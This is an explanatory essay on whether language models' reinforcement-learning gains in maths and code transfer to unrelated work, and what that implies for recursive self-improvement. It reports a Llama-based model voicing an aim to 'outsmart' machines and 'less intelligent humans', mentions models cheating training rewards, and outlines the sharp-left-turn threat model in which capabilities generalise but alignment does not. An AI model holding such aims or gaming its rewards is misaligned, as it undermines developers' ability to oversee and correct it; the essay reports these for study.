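# Whether AI Systems' Gains in Broad Skills Carry Beyond Their Training Distribution

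## What the question asks

In machine learning, transfer is the effect that training on one set of tasks has on performance at another set. It can help, make no difference or do harm. The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 could only play chess, so transfer was hardly an issue. Today's large language models draft contracts, write software and prove theorems, yet their developers focus much of the later training on a few kinds of task. Broad skills are abilities that many kinds of task require, such as planning, reasoning or learning from feedback. Researchers disagree about whether the later training improves these skills or mostly improves performance on the tasks practised. Arguments about recursive self-improvement, a process in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements, depend heavily on the answer.

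Take a model that practises mathematics problems and gets better at them. Does it also get better at answering legal questions, at planning a project, at choosing which experiment to run next? Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, came close to running this test. They took two language models, Qwen3-14B from the Chinese company Alibaba and Gemma-3-12B from Google, trained both on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and scored each before and after on 18 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Five of the results, in per cent:

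| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Tool use (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

Both models improved at mathematics. On planning, science and tool use, their scores moved in opposite directions, although both had trained on the same problems. The comparison is imperfect because Google had already trained its model to follow instructions, while the Qwen model had no such training. The questions in ACPBench are also about actions and plans in small formal worlds, which is quite different from planning a real project.

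The nearest evidence on law comes from *Breaking Barriers* (2025), in which Hu, Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 mathematics problems and saw its scores fall on a group of tests covering law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. There is less evidence on choosing experiments. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that practised mathematics while directing its own study. The model gained 2.3 percentage points on a test of learning from supplied material, but it only tied with one of the comparison systems on the part about empirical discovery and simulation.

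### How a language model comes by its skills

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they feed it an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers. The resulting base model has learned a good deal about contract law, organic chemistry and cookery, because predicting text on those subjects requires it. But it is an unreliable assistant, and may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

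Supervised fine-tuning adapts the base model to a particular use by training it to imitate answers that people or stronger models have written. For instance, Cheng and colleagues also trained versions of their two models on 40,000 worked mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts instead of learning from worked answers. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. In the experiment that produced the table above, each round of training used 512 problems, and the model made 16 attempts at each. The program then reinforced the attempts that scored better than the others at the same problem. After 200 rounds, the model had made about 1.6 million attempts.

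An important distinction is whether the reward used in training comes from human judgement or from an automatic check. Nathan Lambert illustrates both in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When a model is asked to explain opportunity cost, somebody has to judge whether the explanation is clear, accurate and complete, and developers usually train a second model to predict such judgements. When a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a one-line program can compare its answer with 77 and return a reward of 1 or 0. Rewards computed by an automatic check are called verifiable rewards. For code, the check runs the program. For example, a function that should return Fibonacci numbers has to give 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10.

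This is why mathematics and programming became the usual training grounds. The checks take almost no resources, can run millions of times, and are harder for the trained model to exploit than a model of human preferences. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described RL with verifiable rewards as the "de facto new major stage" of training in a review of 2025 that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted. Lambert finds it remarkable that such a simple loop produces gains on unseen questions and also on "(some) domains" that the model never saw.

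But much valuable work has no such check. No program can return 1 or 0 for whether a legal strategy is sound or an experiment is well chosen, at least not quickly. Developers can train models cheaply in mathematics and code, and they want the benefits to carry over to everything else.

### What "out of distribution" leaves open

A system's training distribution is the range of tasks and data it trained on and how often each appeared. A task is out of distribution when it differs from the training tasks. *Contextures* (2025), a theoretical work on how models form internal representations, defines out-of-distribution generalisation as the problem of whether a model trained on one distribution can perform well on another, and calls it extremely hard in theory and in practice.

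Taken literally, though, the label covers almost anything. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) starts from the broadest definition, on which any difference between test and training distributions counts as a shift, and concedes at once that it is too broad to be useful. Recent papers on RL show the trouble this causes:

- In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model learns to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, and the "out-of-domain" tests are four other benchmarks of mathematical reasoning.
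- In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), a model trains on mathematics, and "out-of-domain" means general logic puzzles and short programming tasks.
- For Hu and colleagues, a model that trained on mathematics goes out of domain when it meets programming, law or medicine.

The phrase "improves out of domain" could mean that a model's gains carried over from one mathematics test to another or from algebra to legal work, so it is informative only when the author states how the domains differ.

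Lambert's prime-number problem can illustrate the main kinds. For a model that has practised on the primes below 20, a question about the primes below 30 is a new instance. A question about the primes below a million is a harder instance, because the same method takes far more steps and one slip spoils the result. A new format keeps the arithmetic the same but places the question in the middle of a long email, for example, or requires the answer in exact syntax for another program. A tax calculation belongs to a new domain, though it still proceeds step by step to a figure that someone can check. Deciding whether a witness is credible requires a new kind of reasoning. Hu and colleagues call this kind "unstructured", meaning that it follows no fixed sequence of operations and has to cope with ambiguity and missing information.

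These differences have no clear order from small to large, and several can occur together. After training on mathematics, Qwen's score fell eight points in a new domain, tool use, and an example from Cheng and colleagues suggests that a failure to follow the required format contributed. Asked for five facts about axolotls, the original model issued one correct request to the right tool. The trained model issued the same request, but then made up the tool's replies and repeated the call, and the grader marked it wrong. The model could still choose the tool, but it no longer stopped where the format required. One example cannot explain the whole fall, but it shows how a score can mix a loss of skill with a change of habit.

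*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 449 papers on how language systems generalise and acknowledged that "domain" has no precise definition. It also noted that researchers rarely know what was in a large model's pretraining data, a problem that has grown since. A question about contract law is well outside a set of 48,000 mathematics problems, but it is probably well within the text from which the base model learned. Anyone who claims that a task is out of distribution therefore has to specify the stage of training as well as the kind of difference.

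### Three pairs that are easy to confuse

A high score on new tasks does not show that training improved performance on them. After mathematics training, the two models in the table scored almost the same on planning, with 66.1 for Qwen and 65.0 for Gemma, but Qwen had gained 11.8 points and Gemma had lost 4.3. High scores can also come from contamination, which occurs when the test questions appeared in the model's training data.

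Even a before-and-after comparison may leave the cause of a change unclear. Hu and colleagues first compared 18 publicly available models with the versions they were made from, but the models' developers had used different data, algorithms and settings, any of which might explain a change. So Hu and colleagues also trained three models themselves, using the same starting point and settings and varying only the subject matter: mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive questions. This control makes it much easier to attribute differences between the three models to the subject matter they were trained on.

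The same experiment also illustrates the difference between a general learning algorithm and a general system, which are easily confused. The algorithm was general in that it trained all three models and would presumably have worked for a fourth subject too. But none of the three models made a statistically significant overall gain outside its own subject. Even an algorithm that can learn anything leaves most of the work to people if they must supply new data and a new reward for each task. Fitting a system to one task by supplying its data, rewards and practice environments is task-specific engineering, and a trained system that is itself general would need much less of it.

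Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, pictures advanced AI as something like a very able fifteen-year-old in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The fifteen-year-old knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor, and Sutskever prefers this picture to one of a finished mind that already knows how to do every job. An AI like the fifteen-year-old would be general because it learns new work readily after training, without engineers preparing each lesson.

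Finally, a model can have broad skills because its training covered many kinds of task or because what it learned carries over to new ones. Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would bet on the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are more like the first. He adds that AI companies have teams that keep producing new RL environments, often with well-known benchmarks in mind. A model trained in a thousand such environments may look broadly skilled because testers tend to examine it on the kinds of task those environments cover.

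Patel raises the possibility that pretraining works in much the same way. Base models may seem versatile because the internet already contains practice material for nearly everything, and they may generalize little beyond it. Sutskever replies, reasonably, that it is very hard to tell how a model relies on its pretraining data, so the question remains open. The source of a model's breadth hardly matters to a customer with an ordinary task, but it matters a great deal for work that is new to everyone, because the training data can't have covered it.

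### How strong a claim?

People who say that AI skills "generalise" may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that gains carry over to new instances of the tasks practised. The results on MATH500 support this, and few researchers would dispute it. A stronger claim is that gains carry over to related domains, such as from mathematics to programming. The results in the table are less consistent here, with a rise of 5.9 points for Qwen and 0.3 for Gemma. The strongest claim is that gains carry over to unrelated domains, so that practice at equations improves legal judgement or the choice of experiments. In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded that experts disagreed about whether reasoning gains would extend beyond mathematics and programming, and called for more tests in areas such as law and science.

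If researchers call two domains related only after seeing a gain pass between them, the claim that gains transfer between related domains can never be proved wrong. Hu and colleagues avoid this by sorting subjects according to the kind of reasoning they require. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training a model in any of four domains (mathematics, science, logic and puzzles) improved its mathematics, but its logic and puzzle scores hardly changed unless it was trained on those directly. A claim about transfer therefore has to name both the domain used for training and the domain that improved.

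If the strongest claim is true, practice on problems whose answers are easy to check could make models better at AI research and at dangerous tasks that nobody trained them for or thought to test. Each advance could then speed up the next until progress outpaced safeguards. If only the weaker claims are true, people will have to build data and checks for each new ability, which would slow progress and give regulators and safety researchers more warning.

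## Proposals for systems that improve without task-by-task engineering

Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid building data and checks for each new ability. Different proposals remove the need for people to supply worked examples, write practice problems or even design the learning algorithm, but none removes all of the human work. A method that needs little human help with any one task may still have to learn every task from scratch.

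### Self-play in games

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself. The best-known examples come from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Its AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without studying human games and reached superhuman play within three days. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Eliezer Yudkowsky took that speed as evidence that AI could advance very quickly.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a training loop that works like this:

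1. A neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result.
2. A search uses these outputs to explore 800 possible continuations, concentrating on promising moves, and then picks a move. Because it looks ahead, it usually chooses better than the network alone.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules score the result as a win (+1), a draw (0) or a loss (−1).
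4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual results.

The better network then guides a better search, which gives the network better moves to learn from. Training minimises (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖², where z is the actual result, v is the predicted result, and π and p are the move probabilities from the search and the network. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, small.

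AlphaZero started from random play. Within four hours it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, and the fully trained version lost none of 100 games against it. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a game program could be both general and strong. But it was the algorithm that was general. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the networks differed even in their inputs and outputs:

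| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of input describing the board | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves the network can output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |

The chess network could not take a shogi position as input. People also had to design a way of encoding the board and supply the rules, which the search used to work out what each move would lead to.

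*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a system whose search does not use the game's rules. One part of its network condenses the board or screen into an internal summary. A second part predicts how a move would change that summary and what reward would follow, and a third predicts good moves and the eventual outcome. The search runs entirely on these predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and beat the previous best system on 42 of 57 Atari games.

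Each game again had its own training run. MuZero still needed an environment to act in, a list of the legal moves at each real turn, and a score. These systems achieved superhuman play without human examples, but they were not a test of transfer. Most work outside games has neither a simulator nor a score.

### Computation in place of human knowledge

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued from the history of AI in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers tend to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, he wrote, but simpler methods that can use more computation eventually overtake it. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he recommends two methods, search and learning.

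AlphaZero fits the lesson because much of its computation went into learning before it played its rivals, when 5,000 specialised chips generated its practice games. During play it searched far less than Stockfish, examining about 80,000 chess positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Sutton considers a method successful if it keeps improving as computers get faster, without new human insight into each domain. A method can meet this standard without producing systems that transfer their skills to new tasks. A laboratory could follow his advice and still need a new training run for every task, as DeepMind did. Someone also has to decide what the system should achieve and how to measure it.

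In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, apply similar reasoning to AI agents in the wider world. They argue that a system that imitates people will struggle to go far beyond what people know. They propose agents that act over months or years, observe the consequences and learn from rewards measured in the world. The aim is an agent that keeps learning and discovers things no person knew. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and activity. The user would supply the goal and some feedback, and the system would learn which measurements matter for it.

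The essay proposes a direction but reports no experiment of its own. One difficulty is speed. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, but a health assistant can observe only one night's sleep per user per day.

### Learning to learn

In the proposals above, people design the learning algorithm. Meta-reinforcement learning tries to train the algorithm too, using two loops. In the inner loop, an agent gets a limited number of tries at a new task, such as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In the outer loop, training adjusts the agent so that it scores well across thousands of such rows. Memorising one row's payouts doesn't help with the next, so the agent has to learn a strategy, such as sampling each machine and then settling on the best. After training, it can handle a new row using its memory of recent tries, without further adjustment to the network.

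People still supply the family of tasks and the reward. An agent trained on slot-machine tasks, for example, may have learned only how to learn about slot machines, so the hard test is whether it also learns quickly on tasks outside that family.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist, proposed automating the supply of tasks as well. His 2019 paper on "AI-generating algorithms", or AI-GAs, rests on three pillars:

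- searching automatically for better network architectures;
- learning the learning algorithms themselves;
- generating the environments in which agents learn.

Clune bases his proposal on evolution, a simple process that produced human intelligence without anyone planning the steps. People would have to supply the computing power, the starting conditions and a way to keep the search moving in useful directions. Success would mean producing general intelligence, so it is hard to judge how far partial results support the proposal.

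Early work on the third pillar used small worlds. A 2019 system called POET evolved obstacle courses alongside the agents that had to cross them, and DeepMind's later XLand varied the games as well as the terrain. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPADE* that classical methods of this kind search a fixed space of designs, such as the dimensions of a maze.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, used a much larger space, the set of all computer programs. Two small networks, a generator and a learner, start with random settings. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language, a computer runs them, and the learner practises predicting their output. The generator earns more reward when an output would push the learner further in the direction it has recently been changing. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding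 difficulty, but the output of a program that prints random numbers is very hard to predict and teaches the learner nothing.

The learner trained on no text, images or music, yet its predictions of all three improved steadily with more computation. It also showed a modest ability to learn from examples without any change to its parameters. Given examples of addition, it first copied earlier numbers. After about four examples it got the lower binary digits right, and by the eighth it was getting the higher ones right too.

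This is unusually clean evidence of transfer because the learner had no natural data to draw on. But the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, roughly 500 times fewer than the two models in the mathematics experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Cowsik and colleagues also chose the reward after trying several alternatives, and used web text and DNA to select training settings. They acknowledge that a learner that practises only on invented programs cannot learn facts about the world.

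### Models that write their own training problems

A pretrained language model already has many such facts. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts with pretrained models and has them write their own practice problems. One model alternates between two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input. A computer runs the program to find the output, and rejects any program that crashes or gives different results on two runs. As the solver, the model sees part of this material and has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.

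The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds:

- if the solver always or never succeeds, the reward is 0;
- otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the success rate.

A problem that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts therefore gives the proposer a reward of 0.875, and one it gets right in six of eight gives 0.25. The reward is highest for problems the solver can solve but rarely does, so the problems should get harder as the solver improves.

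The "zero" in the name refers to the number of practice problems that people supplied. They still supplied the pretraining text, the Python system, the three problem types, the reward rules and one trivial starting program, which returns its input. Success would mean steady improvement on tasks that the model did not set for itself.

Zhao and colleagues trained only on problems about code, but average scores on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.5 to 38.4 per cent for a general Qwen model and from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent for a version specialised in code. By comparison, they report an average gain in mathematics of only 0.65 points for six models that other groups had trained on human-written coding problems.

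Differences in starting models complicate that comparison. Four of the six started from an instruction-following version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 in mathematics, so they had less room to improve. The other two started from the same code model as Zhao and colleagues' and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still much less than the 15.2 points gained through self-play. However, the general model trained by self-play ended up only 1.4 points above the instruction-following version, so self-play may largely have drawn out abilities that the model already had from pretraining. Mathematics and code are also related, and a computer can check answers in both.

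Training the proposer made little difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. The variety of problems mattered more, and the mathematics score dropped from 38.4 to 32.0 when they used only output-prediction problems. The method also needs human oversight. While reasoning, a version built on Meta's Llama model wrote of an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

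Many variants followed. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes several, including Agent0, which adds tool use, and SPICE, which bases its questions on documents. *CompassPlay* (2026) addresses a weakness in the proposer's reward, which is that a hard problem isn't necessarily useful. It estimates how much each problem would improve the solver's performance on a fixed set of reference problems, but this means relying again on problems with supplied solutions. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), separates systems that invent tasks within a fixed environment from those that also build the environments.

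SPADE, built by Liu and colleagues, is an ambitious example of the second type. One model writes a complete training environment as a program, such as a game with hidden information, several turns and its own scoring. It also writes a hint. The same model then plays the game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. The model earns a higher reward as designer if the hint helps a lot, because the game is then probably solvable but just beyond the model's current ability. In one game, the hint raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.65. A second part of the reward favours games that the model wins about half the time.

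Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion internal numbers in this way, and its average over eight benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 58.3. A copy that trained on an existing collection of 400 hand-built environments reached 53.0. The gains were uneven, though:

| Benchmarks | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Four sets of generated puzzles | 13.2 |
| Graduate-level science | 5.4 |
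| Programming | 4.1 |
| Two mathematics competitions | 1.1 |

About four fifths of the total improvement came from the puzzles, which most resemble the games the model had designed. Liu and colleagues reported results from the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that scored highest on these same benchmarks, which probably overstates the improvement.

SPADE still depends on human writing. Its designer role draws on 15,000 documents about mathematics and science, and without them the model at one point produced the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. Liu and colleagues also note that the model cannot design environments more complex than it can express, and that people wrote the learning algorithm, which SPADE never changes.

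### Buying practice for each kind of work

AI companies have meanwhile taken a more direct approach and spent large sums building or buying RL environments for the work they want their models to do. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers. A typical environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program with hundreds of tasks, such as making a table of revenue by region, and an automatic grader that compares each result with a reference solution. Other environments imitate a holiday-rental website, a financial data terminal or a software project with a bug to fix.

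The training loop is standard RL, and people supply nearly everything around it. Experts write the tasks, engineers build the software, and reviewers check that a model can't earn the reward by cheating, for example by looking up a later version of the code in which the bug is already fixed. The tasks must also be the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task it always or never completes. Buyers therefore often want an initial success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent.

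Barber and Denain's sources put most tasks at $200 to $2,000 each. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost about $300,000. According to a press report they cite, Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. The computation costs even more. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, credit major recent gains in AI capabilities to companies' growing use of computation for RL.

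A company would call this approach a success if its models reliably did the tasks they practised. Whether the approach also produces broad skills depends on which of two interpretations is right.

On one reading, each environment improves performance only on its own kind of work and perhaps on closely related work, so every new job needs a new environment.

On the other reading, training in enough different environments produces general skill. Tricks that suit one environment fail in the next, so training increasingly favours habits that help almost everywhere, such as gathering information before acting and checking the result. Beyond some point, the model would handle new kinds of work without special practice. Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar choice with Sutskever when they discussed models that win coding competitions but show poor judgement about real software. Developers could add environments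 that train judgement, or look for a way to make learning in one environment improve performance in others.

SPADE offers some evidence for each reading. When Liu and colleagues had the model design games for six types of skill instead of two, the average score rose from 53.7 to 58.3, with larger gains in science and programming as well as on puzzles. The variety reading predicts this result, although the science documents behind the games may have helped with the science questions. A separate experiment fits the coverage reading better. After the model designed environments for practising the use of software tools, it gained 13.9 points on the benchmark whose tasks most resembled those environments, and 5.7 and 3.6 on two others.

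The market for training environments gives ambiguous evidence about transfer. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities, and demand is growing for environments based on office work. This demand could suggest that practice at mathematics and code isn't enough, since companies would otherwise have less reason to buy replicas of spreadsheet programs. But even if transfer were strong, a company might pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for reliable performance at work that many customers need. A better test would be to exclude one kind of work from training entirely and see whether models get better at it as the number of other environments grows.

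## What arguments about recursive self-improvement assume

The most important kind of work to exclude in such a test would be AI research, because recursive self-improvement depends on it. The mathematician I. J. Good (1962) described such a process when he imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one.

Good (1965) gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

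Good's definition assumes a machine that is skilled at everything, and therefore at designing machines. His argument doesn't cover a system that excels at mathematics and code but has mediocre judgement, which is closer to what developers have built.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considered Good's starting point far higher than necessary. He asked how much a system gains when it uses its abilities to improve itself, and compared this process to a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky similarly distinguished a "fizzle", in which each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, from gradual growth and from an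 explosion.

### The premises

Together, the two versions of the argument rest on roughly five premises:

1. People can build a machine that matches the best human researchers at designing AI systems. This needs skill to carry over to any part of the research that developers cannot train directly.
2. The machine can design a successor that is better at AI research. This also needs skill to carry over, because a successor that scores higher on coding tests may be no better at choosing experiments.
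3. Each improvement makes the next one easier by enough to offset the fact that researchers use up the easy ideas first. This is a premise about returns and does not need transfer.
4. Shortages of chips, slow experiments and long training runs do not hold the process back. This does not need transfer either.
5. The machines come to surpass people at other work too, such as law, medicine or persuasion. This needs either skill that carries over or new training in each domain.

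Much of the older debate concerns the third premise. The argument against it is that good solutions are rare among an enormous number of possibilities, so each equal gain in ability may take several times as much work as the last. Chess programs behave somewhat like this, since multiplying the computing power adds only a fixed amount to a program's rating. Yudkowsky replies that in human evolution, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, which suggests that intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve.

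AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of arguments for sudden jumps in AI, questions this use of evolution. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, so its timetable may be a poor guide to how hard it is to improve at science. The review also points out that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate everything else. Neither side's evidence comes from AI systems doing AI research, so it can support only rough expectations.

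### Two routes to broad ability

The fifth premise could come true by a direct or an indirect route, and much of the evidence bears on only one of them.

In the direct route, skill gained in training carries over by itself. A model practises mathematics and code, becomes better at reasoning in general, and so improves at AI research, law and everything else that requires reasoning. Good's machine has this kind of breadth.

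In the indirect route, a system is good at AI research and perhaps at little else. It invents better training methods, and people or other programs use them to train new models in fields such as law and medicine, so breadth comes from retraining. Yudkowsky allowed for this possibility, suggesting that an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* might still have outsized abilities in programming, as chess programs do at chess. Such a system could start an intelligence explosion while remaining poor at, say, manipulating people.

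AlphaZero shows why the indirect route is plausible. Its designers did not have to be shogi champions to create a champion shogi program, because they had found a learning algorithm that worked for several games. An AI that only did research might find such algorithms too. But AlphaZero still needed rules and a score for each game, and nobody can reduce contract law to rules and a score. Unless the new algorithms also reduce the need for data and rewards, someone or something has to produce both for every domain.

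Experiments like those of Cheng and Hu, which train a model on mathematics and test it elsewhere, mainly test the direct route. If training on mathematics doesn't improve legal reasoning, that is evidence against skills spreading on their own, but an AI system doing research could still discover a better way to train a legal model. The indirect route depends on whether AI systems can carry out whole research projects, whether the training methods they find work in domains where nobody tuned them, and how much time and computation retraining takes.

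The indirect route still faces part of the transfer problem, because AI research is a mixture of tasks and only some, such as coding, can be checked automatically. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical for this reason. He accepts that RL with verifiable rewards has improved models' coding and mathematics, but argues that this does not show progress in the other abilities that self-improvement needs.

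As evidence, Salvaggio describes an experiment in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers and had to design and run their own experiments. The papers' human authors then graded the work. Salvaggio reports that the agents could handle the engineering but ignored feedback and persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. This counts against the first premise, and therefore against both routes, for the models tested. The weakness may not be permanent, since developers could try to train agents to recognise a failed approach.

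### One general system or many services

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, contrasts two approaches to building capable AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task. He compares this to electricity, a powerful and general technology that people still had to adapt to each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system handles new tasks with little or no specific training by using what it learned elsewhere. His example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that learned to predict the next word and then did well on other language tasks without training on them.

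Ngo treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, partly because the line between one task and another is somewhat arbitrary. AlphaZero practised against itself and then faced opponents with different styles, which could count as the same task or a new one. Ngo told Daniel Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* that a system in a narrow domain can rely on memorised rules of thumb. A system that faces many environments, has little data or has to work over long periods needs to get more out of less.

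He expects the task-based approach to handle much of the work for which data is plentiful, perhaps including most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. But it may never, in practice, extend to work such as running a company, because there are too few chief executives to learn from and their decisions depend on too much of the world for anyone to simulate. A system would have to learn planning and judgement on other tasks and apply them to this one.

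AI research seems to include some work with plentiful training data and some with little. Developers can generate millions of small coding problems and short experiments. They have far fewer examples of people choosing a research direction that proved successful years later, or deciding how to allocate a year's supply of chips. If Ngo is right, task-based training could automate the first kind of work well before the second.

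Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that neither recursive improvement nor broad ability requires a single general system. He pictures a growing collection of specialised AI services. Some translate languages or help to design machines, while others carry out the tasks that make up AI research, including developing new services. The collection as a whole could then learn to do almost anything, although no single system in it would need to. Improvement would happen across many research tools, without any agent rewriting itself.

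This is a version of the indirect route in which breadth grows one service at a time. Drexler expects it to leave people with more control because they can direct and check each service separately, though he warns that such services could also help people build dangerous agents or do harm directly. The main uncertainty is whether the development services could obtain the data and checks for work like running a company. Ngo doubts that building systems task by task will scale that far. The market for training environments is an early, mostly human version of a development service, and its prices give some idea of the cost of adding each new kind of work.

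### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson have argued for years about whether one AI project could pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expects broad ability to come from many specialised parts, built by many firms that learn from one another. Yudkowsky puts more weight on a system's architecture (its basic design), which he thinks could substitute for much accumulated knowledge.

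Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero's success in 2017 as support for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program played better than earlier versions that had drawn on human Go knowledge, and its design was simpler, with one neural network instead of two. A single laboratory had built it without relying on a market of other companies for parts. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to being far stronger than them, without any self-improvement. Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, but he thought progress should have looked slower and more piecemeal if Hanson were right.

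Hanson replied that computer science has long produced simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. People solve most real problems by combining many such tools, and managing the combination is the hard part. He argued that the relevant comparison is between one system and the rest of the world across a range of tasks about as broad as the economy, and that a Go program is narrow on that scale.

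Hanson also questioned how much to infer from a single success. In most fields, most progress comes from many small advances rather than a few large ones. He calls progress "lumpy" when large advances account for more of it. He thought one big advance in AI should hardly change an estimate of how often such advances happen, just as one big earthquake should hardly change an estimate of how often big earthquakes happen. He considered two big AI advances in a row stronger evidence.

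Hanson also proposed testing this with citations. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should receive a larger share of citations than in other fields. Citations follow nearly the same pattern across most disciplines, and he expected recent machine learning to fit it. AI Impacts is also cautious about AlphaZero, because a jump in one of many areas is little help in predicting where the next will occur. The group had confirmed only about five technologies in which one advance equaled more than ten years of earlier progress.

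Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero, which learned only one game, was evidence of fast learning but not of breadth. The rest of his view has held up less well. His estimate at the time that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress now looks far too long. A single language model can also write software and draft contracts without a separately built component for each, although its breadth may only reflect the range of its training text.

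### Whether good behaviour carries over as far as skill

If an AI system's skills carry over widely, it matters whether the behaviour its developers trained into it does too. In 2022 Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's capabilities begin to generalise to many new domains but its alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue the aims its developers intended, does not generalise as far.

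Soares argues that reality corrects mistaken beliefs in every domain. A system with false ideas about chemistry will see its experiments fail, whatever it is trying to achieve. Nothing comparable corrects a system whose aims differ from those its developers intended, because it can pursue the wrong aim very successfully. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and the abilities it produced eventually took people to the Moon. Yet people also use contraception, so their skills carried over to the modern world much better than the aim natural selection had "trained" for.

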